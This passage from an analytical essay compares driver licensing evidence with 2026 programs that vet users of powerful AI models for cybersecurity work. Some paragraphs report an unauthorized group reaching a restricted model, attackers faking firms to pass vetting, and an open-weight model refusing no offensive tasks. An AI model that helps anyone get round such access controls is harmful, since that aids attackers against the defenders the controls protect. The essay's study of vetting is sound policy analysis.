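| Missed court date, unpaid fine or fraudulent application | 1.89 | 2.45 |
| Unpaid child support | 1.32 | 1.71 |
| Men under 25 with a valid license | 1.33 | 1.37 |
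| All drivers with a valid license | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Crash risk relative to drivers with a valid license. Selected groups, from Gebers and DeYoung.*

The figures at the top are partly circular, since only people who had crashed could enter the first group. The lower rows are more informative. Parents who owed child support had crashed about as often as men under 25 with valid licenses, whom no state suspends as a group for their above-average crash rate. The parents did have more of the serious crashes.

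Suspending people over unpaid fines selects them partly by their ability to pay, because a driver who commits the same offense and pays the ticket keeps the license. One argument for these suspensions is that 1.89 is well above average and many of the people suspended had ignored traffic tickets. But states can already suspend drivers with many violations through the points system, which picks out a much riskier group.

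Few people who drove while suspended were caught and convicted, and Gebers and DeYoung also worried that adding more grounds for suspension would spread enforcement over people who posed little danger. California's impoundment law also matched risk poorly, covering some low-risk drivers but excluding two of the riskiest groups, people with too many points and people who had been uninsured when they crashed. Gebers and DeYoung recommended ending suspension for offenses unrelated to driving, although for child support this would require a change in federal law.

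Several nonprofit law firms sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2016 on behalf of low-income drivers, and in 2017 the legislature ended license suspensions for failing to pay traffic fines. Many other states have since ended or narrowed theirs. But Pinski found in 2022 that California and most other states still used suspension to enforce a wide range of other laws.

### Licenses for undocumented migrants

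States can also refuse a license for reasons unrelated to driving. From 1 January 1994, California required people applying for or renewing a license to show that they were in the country legally. This probably increased the share of unlicensed drivers who were undocumented. If undocumented drivers were safer than other unlicensed drivers, the risk for the whole group should have fallen.

Brar found no systematic change in the relative risk of unlicensed drivers, which averaged 2.96 in the seven years before the law and 2.86 in the 16 years after it, and concluded that undocumented drivers were just as hazardous as other unlicensed drivers. The data are too noisy to support such a firm conclusion. Yearly values ranged from 1.84 to 4.10, so a modest difference between the two kinds of driver could easily go unnoticed. Nobody knew how much the makeup of the unlicensed group had changed, either.

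In 2015 California began to offer licenses regardless of immigration status. Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence (2017), in *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety*, compared counties where many people took up the new licenses with counties where few did. Hit-and-run crashes fell by roughly 7% to 10% in the counties with more new license holders, but neither total crashes nor fatal crashes clearly changed. The most likely explanation is that most of these people were already driving. Licensing did not put many more drivers on the road or make people noticeably better at driving, but it gave the new license holders less reason to flee after a crash, because they no longer risked losing the car or drawing the attention of immigration officers for driving without a license.

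This result conflicts with Brar's less than it seems to. Brar measured how often unlicensed drivers cause fatal crashes, and the later study also found no effect on fatal crashes. The effect it did find was on what drivers do after a crash. The study covers only the first year, though, and more people might start driving over a longer period.

Licensing more drivers could also increase insurance coverage. In Washington State, 82% of the unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes had no valid liability insurance, which leaves the people they injure with little chance of compensation. A license makes it easier to buy insurance, but some of these drivers presumably went without it because of the cost, which a license would not change.

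### Ireland's repeat learner permits

In Ireland, people could stay on the road legally for decades without passing a test. A learner permit there normally lasts two years. To get a third permit, a learner had to have taken a driving test or applied for one, according to a minister's answer to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021). Applying was enough because waiting times could be long, and a learner whose permit expired could not take the test. But a learner could also book a test, not take it, and renew the permit for another year.

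By September 2025 nearly 63,000 people in Ireland, or 19% of all learners, had renewed their learner permits for cars three or more times. The Irish Times' *Learner drivers will have to sit test after four years* (2025) reported that about 38,000 of them had never taken a test. Ireland's Road Safety Authority (RSA) said that more than 22,000 people were on their 10th to 20th permit and that 14 had reached at least their 30th. RSA (2025) gives an average age of 37 for repeat holders. Michael Murphy, who chairs the parliamentary transport committee, complained that the system was unfair to learners who prepared and took the test. In July and August 2025, 2,000 candidates missed their tests without canceling, while others waited for a place.

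In 2014, the authority had committed to dealing with the problem. A minister blamed the delay on the pandemic and waiting times for tests, according to the Irish Examiner's *Learner drivers to be forced to take driving test after four years*. The government signed new rules in November 2025 and gave learners a year to get ready. The number of people on their third or later permit did not fall in that year and reached 73,000 by the end of October 2026. Of these, 35,000 had booked and paid for a test, according to The Irish Times' *Loophole enabling drivers to stay on roads without taking test finally closed* (2026), which dates the original plan to 13 years earlier.

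Ducrocq (2026) reports in *New Learner Driver Rules To Take Effect Tomorrow As Road Deaths Rise* that from 1 November, anyone who wants a third or fourth learner permit must have taken a test within the previous two years. The fourth permit lasts only one year and there is no fifth, so the learner must then start again with the theory test and compulsory lessons.

The new rule still does not require anyone to pass the driving test. Someone who fails every test can remain a learner for seven years and then start again, though with more expense and trouble than before. It is unclear how much the change will improve safety. Learners who have a qualified driver beside them rarely crash, at least in the countries that have studied them. The danger comes mainly from learners who drive alone, which was already illegal, and the Irish figures do not show how many do. Some of them will now qualify.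 Others may let the permit lapse and keep driving, and would then count as unlicensed drivers instead of learners.

### What driving limits do to school and work

Restrictions also burden people who obey them. Teenagers who cannot drive may lose jobs or find it harder to attend school. However, graduated licensing in the United States seems to have reduced the number of teenagers who leave school early.

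Bostwick and Severen (2023), in *Driving, Dropouts, and Drive-Throughs*, used the differences between states in when they adopted graduated licensing and in their school-leaving ages. If limits on driving affect whether 16-year-olds stay in school, the effect should appear only in states that allow them to leave at that age. A change in dropout in states where 16-year-olds had to stay would suggest that something else was happening at the same time.

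The laws reduced dropout at 16 by 1.1 percentage points, or 28% of the average rate, where students could legally leave school at that age, with no sign of a change elsewhere. The data come from a national survey, conducted each March, of whether people were enrolled in school the previous week, so the few 16-year-olds who had already graduated count as dropouts.

A 2024 revision of Bostwick and Severen's (2022) working paper estimates the reduction at 1.15 points. At 17, the affected teenagers were still 0.95 points more likely to be in school, so most had not just delayed leaving by a few months. The revised abstract reports a lasting gain in education. According to one sentence in the introduction, the affected adults were less likely to have a high school diploma, but this appears to be a mistake because it contradicts the rest of the paper.

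In the same places, about 115 more of every 10,000 16-year-olds stayed in school. The number who had a job or were looking for one fell by 176 per 10,000, or 7.5%.

Bostwick and Severen tested whether teenagers stayed in school because they could not get to a job, using a model in which each teenager chooses school, work, both or neither. They concluded that work and school do not compete much, that teenagers worked less because jobs were harder to reach, and that they stayed in school because they had less access to leisure. This explanation depends on the model's assumptions and is less certain than the changes in schooling and work themselves. It is consistent with other research they cite, which found that graduated licensing reduced teenage crime and pregnancy.

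The strictest laws, which barred 16-year-olds from driving alone, brought no such fall in dropout rates. Perhaps limiting late-night driving removes distractions, while a complete ban also makes it harder to get to school. If so, the educational benefit supports moderate restrictions but not a higher driving age.

Losses probably vary widely around these averages. A 16-year-old in a city with buses loses little when the law delays a license, while one on a farm 15 miles from the nearest employer may lose any chance of a job. Lost wages also matter more to some families than to others. The estimates leave out the value of trips to see friends or play sports, which are most of the trips that a passenger limit or night curfew prevents.

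### Great Britain's long refusal

For more than a decade, British ministers have cited the same drawbacks as a reason not to adopt full graduated licensing. Kinnear and colleagues recommended such a system in a 2013 review and estimated that it would prevent 4,471 casualties a year. In British statistics, a casualty is anyone killed or injured in a crash, and most casualties have only slight injuries.

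Any such estimate has to take the size of the effect from places that already have graduated licensing, and the benefit in Britain may be smaller. The clearest reductions abroad were among 16-year-olds, who cannot normally drive a car in Britain, and Queensland's 2007 reform did little to reduce serious crashes among drivers who start at 17. On the other hand, Great Britain would start with far fewer restrictions than Queensland had before the reform.

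Governments have mostly objected that limits on new drivers would restrict young people's freedom and make it harder for them to get to work, college or training, especially in rural areas. Ministers chose instead to test voluntary programs in the Driver2020 trial, but these did not reduce reported collisions. In 2020 ministers set aside further work on graduated licensing because of its possible effect on young people's jobs. The road safety strategy of January 2026 proposed consulting on a minimum learning period before the practical test, but not on restricting passengers or night driving afterward.

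Ministers have proposed new checks on older drivers. Nearly six million people aged 70 and over could face regular eyesight tests, but the government had not announced the final arrangements by late November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Could Your Eyesight Cost You Your Driving Licence?* (2026).

The American evidence gives the government's objection some support, since graduated licensing did reduce teenage employment. But concern about jobs is a good reason to reject a night curfew and a weak one to reject the New South Wales limit on carrying several friends after 11 p.m., which has better evidence behind it. A curfew would stop a 17-year-old from driving home alone after a late shift, while the passenger limit would still allow it. The limit could still disadvantage someone who gives colleagues a lift home, but an exemption for work trips would cover most such cases.

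Northern Ireland, which sets its own licensing rules, has now introduced a limit of this kind. Jervis, in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK’s first graduated licence scheme launches*, asks whether England, Scotland and Wales will follow, as campaigners hope. PACTS, a road-safety charity that leads the Protect Young Drivers campaign, describes a panel of 30 people aged 17 to 24, including some who do not drive, in *Young Drivers’ Commission to give young people a leading voice* (2026). The panel is studying driver training, testing and licensing with help from experts including Kinnear, and PACTS expects it to present its findings in summer 2027.

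While Great Britain holds off on graduated licensing, its new drivers can serve as a comparison group for Northern Ireland's. But Northern Ireland is small, so it may take several years of data on serious crashes to show whether its scheme works.

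## Programs that vet users of powerful AI models

Nobody needs a license to use AI, though some people have proposed an AI driver's license. In 2026, the companies that make the most powerful models began checking who some users were before giving them certain capabilities. They have done this mainly for cybersecurity, because a model that can find a flaw in a program can help people exploit it as well as repair it.

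The programs are less than a year old, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that run them. These accounts amount to case reports, which describe what someone tried without a comparison group.

### One model for the public and another for vetted users

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both give ordinary users a model that blocks most risky cybersecurity work and give vetted users a similar model with fewer blocks. On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. According to VKTR, Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

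Anthropic had reason to worry about giving everyone the version without safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in) for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Many organizations take far longer to install a fix.

Safeguards of this kind mainly judge what a user asks for, but a burglar and a professional hired to test the locks may ask for the same thing. Vetting is an attempt to tell them apart.

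Companies can also share a model's results without giving anyone direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. Since August, business customers have been able to get scans of their code and suggested repairs from Mythos 5, but they cannot tell it to write an attack.

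Google used vetting to give cyber defenders early access to its Gemini 4 Carbon model. It announced the model on 28 October and released it first to selected defenders, with plans to add other partners through its Fairwind Program, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. The model was open to everyone by 10 November, less than two weeks after the announcement (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*).

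### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI announced its program on 5 February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. The company's models would interrupt security work less often for individuals who passed an automated identity check. A limited set of partner organizations could use more permissive models.

OpenAI expanded the program on 14 April, aiming to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend important software. Individuals begin by verifying their identity online, and company teams apply through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Approved applicants get existing models with fewer restrictions for work such as security education and research on software flaws.

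Users who want more access can apply for a higher tier by providing further evidence that they are cyber defenders. In April the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It can also analyze a finished program without the source code, which helps users examine malicious software. OpenAI offered this model first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how OpenAI added GPT-5.5, a newer general model, in May and began a limited preview of the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber.

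An identity check happens before the user has done anything, so OpenAI also needs to see what people do afterward. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their requests. Others reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the work is for. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit access to its more permissive models in both cases.

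OpenAI wants to base access on objective criteria and automate more of the checks. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Picking winners is hard to avoid while the best tools go to a selected group. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms, and that AI companies now help decide which firms get access.

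Checking someone's identity does not reveal what they intend to do, but it may deter misuse because a verified user is easier to trace and can lose access. OpenAI has not shown how large that effect is. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government AI institutes in the United States and Britain so they could test the model's capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can show what the model will do for a user, but not whether the program admits the right users.

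### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. The first partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026). Axios put the number of organizations at about 40, while *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives about 50. In June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

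Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. It was therefore partly a temporary measure, and its value depends on how quickly its members repaired the flaws they found and how soon other developers, including the makers of open-weight models, caught up.

Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it combined the two programs into one with three tiers, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Existing Glasswing members move into the most permissive tier and do not need new approval for current models.

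### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The program's rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three tiers cover the same models, including Mythos, but differ in how much those models will do.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work allowed** | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorized attempts to break into systems, and writing the tools for them | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
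| **Who can apply** | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Approved users** | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

*From Anthropic's rules in early December 2026.*

An individual applying for the Defense tier must have government photo identification, such as a driver license, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization provides its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the program's terms, and organizations must also confirm that they have certain security controls.

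The Red Team tier requires proof of professional standing. A testing firm needs one recognized credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one can show that it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work. A company's own team must prove that the company has a serious security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

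Applicants for the Specialized tier must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Running a power company does not by itself qualify an applicant. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Some of this evidence, such as a listing in a public register, is easy to check. But organizations only attest to their security controls, which for the upper tiers include background checks on staff. For these controls, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word, as North Carolina did with its first driver licenses. Anthropic also does not test applicants itself. The nearest equivalent to a driving test is a certificate from a professional body, which is evidence of skill but little evidence of intent.

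For organizations, Anthropic mostly vets the employer rather than each user. An administrator then decides which employees get access, but in the upper two tiers those employees must belong to the team named in the application. On Anthropic's Team plan, which is eligible only for the Defense tier, approval covers every user in the organization.

Under an October version of the rules, Anthropic might turn an organization down because its main business is not defense or because Anthropic cannot confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organization to share its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It could therefore refuse an honest applicant because of the country the applicant works in or the customers it serves.

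### Forbidden uses, records and withdrawal

Anthropic forbids users approved at any tier from carrying out mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, physical damage, extortion or election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, though this rule applies only to people who state their intent. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place.

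Approved users may work only on their own organization's systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Independent research on flaws also counts as internal use if it follows the program's rules. In an approved managed service, a security firm's staff use the model and send the customer a finished report or repair, and the customer never gives the model instructions. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let customers instruct the model themselves.

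Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and the program requires human review of automated warnings by default. Organizations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models may use the program internally with no data retained. This exemption may be necessary for organizations with very sensitive data, but it removes a record that could reveal misuse by insiders. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

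Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Providing an unapproved service to customers is grounds for removal. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit on users in the upper two tiers, all its workspaces automatically lose the program's access until the number comes down. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days and keep using the public models in the meantime. The rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

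Vetting also fails if a stranger can use an approved account. From 15 December, Defense members must use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived API keys, the codes that let software connect to a model. VKTR reported that an unauthorized group gained access to one of Anthropic's restricted models within days of its launch.

### How the US government came to approve customers

At first the companies decided for themselves whom to admit, but that began to change in spring 2026. Claims Journal reported that by early May the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to give more organizations access to Mythos.

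On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The government would also work with industry to choose "trusted partners", who would get these models before the public. The order described both measures as voluntary and said it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

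On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Quartz (2026) reported roughly 100 approved organizations. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone.

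OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told employees much the same in a memo, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The restriction on GPT-5.6 was brief, and general release followed on 9 July.

The government also lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Reports conflict on the timing, with PYMNTS placing the change near the agreement with OpenAI and Quartz still describing Fable 5 as restricted in July. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that both models had become available after the security work.

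Approved organizations regained access to Mythos 5 while Fable 5, a safer model meant for the public, was still unavailable. The government was willing to rely on vetting users before it was willing to rely on Anthropic's safeguards.

Many security experts thought the restrictions on Fable 5 were unjustified. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said almost nobody in the industry believed they had a factual basis. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one without any law or oversight. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of alarming everyone but accepted that Mythos had advanced cyber capabilities. One can think the government was right to take the risk seriously and still agree with Trahan that it needed clear rules.

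### The trusted partner list

In July, CNBC reported that a new program called Gold Eagle would require companies to get the US government's approval for the partners in any model launch. According to Quartz, a White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said their timing and scope were up to the companies. Anthropic has since described Gold Eagle as an effort to coordinate software repairs, so the program's role in deciding access is unclear.

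The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and showed it to leading AI companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework calls for detailed logs of who uses the models, and that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access or whether foreign governments could qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described whitelist membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

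The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises that the government may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration.

Without published criteria, a rejected company cannot tell what to improve, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat applicants alike. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warns that an administration could secretly give one political party access and deny it to another. The example is hypothetical, and the article accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security institute RUSI, argues that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security.

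Secrecy has some justification, since publishing how the government measures cyber capabilities could help attackers or foreign rivals. But that is a much stronger reason to keep the tests of models secret than to hide the qualifications of a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards institute, publish criteria based on what an organization does, while government agencies keep the final decisions.

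Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the framework was still secret on 13 October. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two sources are not independent. As of early December, neither the list nor the criteria for joining it appear to be public. Anthropic's rules are much more open about what applicants need, but its Specialized tier depends partly on a government review whose standards the rules do not explain.

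### Vetting in biology

Biological knowledge that helps a researcher develop a treatment can also help someone make a weapon. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber restrictions. By December it had a Life Sciences Verification Program, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists cyber defenders and vetted life scientists as the people who can use that model.

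Approval in one field does not remove the safeguards in the other. This seems sensible, since a hospital's security team rarely needs help with a biological virus. There appear to be no published results yet on whom the biology program has admitted or refused, or whether it has prevented any harm.

### What the published results measure

The largest published result comes from Project Glasswing. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to the October report in Claims Journal. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have so far been rated high or critical in severity.

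The count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but this depends on what the other partners did, and the most active partners may have been the most likely to answer. Flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and some security experts say that many flaws AI tools find are not new or easy to exploit. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of the flaws the partners would have found anyway.

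Even so, 129,000 is a large number, and access to Mythos very likely helped. But that figure measures the benefit of giving the model to defenders, not how many attacks Anthropic prevented by keeping it from everyone else. If Anthropic had released Mythos to the public in April, the same partners might have found the same flaws while attackers used the model too.

Measuring prevented misuse would require knowing how many people would have used the model for attacks, how much it would have helped them, and how many turned to something else. Comparing the organizations that joined Glasswing in April with those that joined in June could show whether early access reduced break-ins, if the two groups were otherwise similar, but that would be evidence about the benefit to defenders rather than about prevented misuse.

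Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published simpler figures that would help in judging how well the vetting for its cybersecurity program works: the number of applications, the share refused, how often it wrongly blocked legitimate work, how much abuse it found among approved users, or how many of them lost access. OpenAI's figures of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams were a target rather than a count of people admitted. Anthropic says that high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer than two weeks, but gives no number. It also acknowledges that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

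When Anthropic released Fable 5, it forecast that the safeguards would activate in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken interventions. This forecast is the closest thing to a figure on blocked work. If malicious users are rare, most interventions will affect honest users, just as most people who failed a driving test meant to prevent fatal crashes would be safe drivers. In a hypothetical million sessions, if the safeguards activated in 2% and caught all 100 malicious sessions, the other 19,900 interventions would affect people who meant no harm. Passing a request to another model disrupts the user's work less than refusing it outright, but a vetting program that admits honest users quickly could be worthwhile just for sparing them these interruptions.

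Published counts of refusals and revocations would also need careful reading, because a company that revokes no access may have admitted only honest users or may have failed to notice the dishonest ones.

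## How far the comparison between drivers and AI users holds

People proposed licensing AI users well before companies began vetting them. The fullest plan for an AI driver's license dates from 2024, when GPT-4o was among the most capable models. Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would first have to take an online course in safe and ethical use, pass an exam and show identification. The whole process might take five to twelve hours. An international body, such as the standards organization ISO, would set the requirements. Independent organizations would issue the licenses, and governments would audit both the issuers and the companies that run the models.

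The plan leaves out background checks, like those for a gun license, to keep the license cheap and quick to get. It therefore relies on a course and an exam to deal with malicious use, one of the two main risks it was meant to reduce, but someone who plans to defraud strangers can pass an ethics exam as easily as anyone else. Even among honest applicants, driving test results predict crashes only weakly. The better arguments for the plan are that a course might prevent some honest mistakes and that a register of license holders could help investigators after an attack.

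In late 2023, an article in TIME proposed rules for the use of dangerous AI systems. The model was the armed forces, because they give dangerous equipment to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30. Service members must complete courses, apprenticeships or oral exams before they may drive a ship or fire a weapon. An aircraft carrier and its pilots must also qualify together, and an officer with authority to release weapons still needs the captain's permission to launch certain types. Under the proposal, users of dangerous AI systems would undergo vetting and training, their organizations would need separate qualifications, and rules would set who may authorize the most serious decisions. People doing the riskiest work, such as designing biological agents, would have an ID number so that courts and police could trace misuse.

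The article conceded that qualifications might hinder people intent on harm without stopping them. It recommended trying different systems in several places and comparing the results, but nobody appears to have published such a trial.

Newer proposals rely less on exams and more on identity, purpose and records. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a developer first decide which uses justify access to a dangerous capability, then check who the user is, much as banks check their customers. It borrows warning signs from finance, such as a sudden jump in an account's activity or a connection from a country under sanctions. Banks are probably a better comparison than driver licensing because, like AI developers, they are looking for people who lie about their intentions.

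Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the first tier, teaching tools of limited ability, without giving a name. The second would serve research and development, with identity checks that tighten as the systems become more capable. Only vetted organizations could use the third, which holds the most capable systems, and the provider would log everything they did. The tier *T* is the highest that any of four scores indicates:

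*T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)*

The scores cover capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the possible consequences in the system's field (*D*), and the system's intended use and safety record (*S*). A company therefore could not move a powerful model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid. Toh and Jain name legitimate need and organizational responsibility as grounds for access to the top tier, but they don't say how to measure either, which is the hard part of vetting.

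### Licensing developers instead of users

Most published arguments about AI licensing concern the companies that build models. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable systems, which is closer to approving a car for sale than to licensing its driver. The terms are easy to confuse, since a bill published by the New York State Senate uses "operator" for the person who distributes a high-risk AI system and controls its development.

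Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how such licenses could work at three stages. Microsoft, for example, would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one to train a model and another to release it. The conditions could include protection against theft, repeated tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release. Smith argues that regulating only the release would come too late if a foreign government had already stolen the model. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would instead license individual engineers, who would police their own profession.

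The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known case against licensing developers in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so a government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. But training gets cheaper every year. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Policing ever smaller training runs would require increasingly intrusive surveillance, and would delay access to any given capability by a few years at most. Licensing would also protect a handful of large companies from competition, and if thousands of products then relied on the same few models,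 a single flaw could affect all of them.

The two objections are unlikely to both be fully true, because a rule that nobody can enforce will not shut out many competitors. Both could still be partly true if universities and small firms obeyed the rule while criminals and foreign developers ignored it.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), written by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), draws on experience with more than three million radio licenses. Over time, broadcasting licenses came to protect the companies that held them more than the public. They also never stopped pirate stations, one of which was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. "Pirate AI" would be just as easy to set up with open models, and probably harder to find, since running a private copy of a model doesn't reveal its location the way broadcasting does.

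Licensing users is easier to enforce than licensing developers, at least while a company runs the model on its own computers. A developer with enough chips can ignore a license law, but a user can reach a hosted model only through the company's checks. This advantage disappears once someone releases a model of similar ability for download. User licensing therefore depends on some control over developers, which Toh and Jain accept by ruling out public downloads of top-tier models.

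### Well-meaning beginners and deliberate attackers

| | Driving | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main concern** | Beginners' mistakes | Deliberate misuse | Deliberate misuse |
| **How an unapproved person gets in** | With the car key | By deceiving the company or using someone else's account | By downloading the files and finding enough computing power |
| **What identifies the person** | License plates, police, witnesses | Account details and logs | Often nothing |
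| **What withdrawal does** | Most people keep driving, but probably less | The account stops working at once | Nothing |

The first row matters most for how far the driving evidence applies. Graduated licensing manages people who mostly want to drive safely and get better with practice. Someone using AI to break into computers is likely to become more dangerous with practice, so a rule that gives experienced users more freedom could help that person most.

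Attackers also adapt to the check. A criminal applying for a cybersecurity program has a strong incentive to register a company and build a plausible website, whereas a 17-year-old does not study safe drivers in order to impersonate one. Studies of ordinary teenagers therefore provide little evidence of how well a check works against people trying to defeat it. The closest driving evidence comes from New Delhi, where agents took payment to get licenses for men who could not drive.

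Some AI users are more like beginners. TIME's example is a lawyer who has ChatGPT prepare a legal brief without understanding the chatbot's limits. Training or practice might help such people, but nobody appears to have measured whether AI users' mistakes decline over their first months, as new drivers' crashes do.

AI companies have an advantage over the police in enforcement. A license plate identifies a car rather than its driver, and the police see only a tiny share of all trips. A company that hosts a model can log every request and close an account within seconds. But the logs do not show what the person intended, and a banned user can try to sign up again under another name or move to an open-weight model.

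### What open-weight models do to the gate

How long a restriction on a hosted model stays useful depends largely on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore have removed Ergo but left the 93-day gap unchanged.

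The lag seems longer in cybersecurity, the main field in which companies vet users. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two older open-weight models and measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so comparing them cannot show whether the lag has changed since.

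Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April 2026. A lag of six to seven months from that date would have ended by early November. The lag could be longer for a restricted model, because rival developers cannot get access to study it. Even so, vetting seems to delay attackers by months rather than years.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded in June that it was already too late to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. Two reports offer evidence for this view. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or risky biology tasks in a safety evaluation. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.2's successor turned published browser fixes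 into working attacks before users had received the updates.

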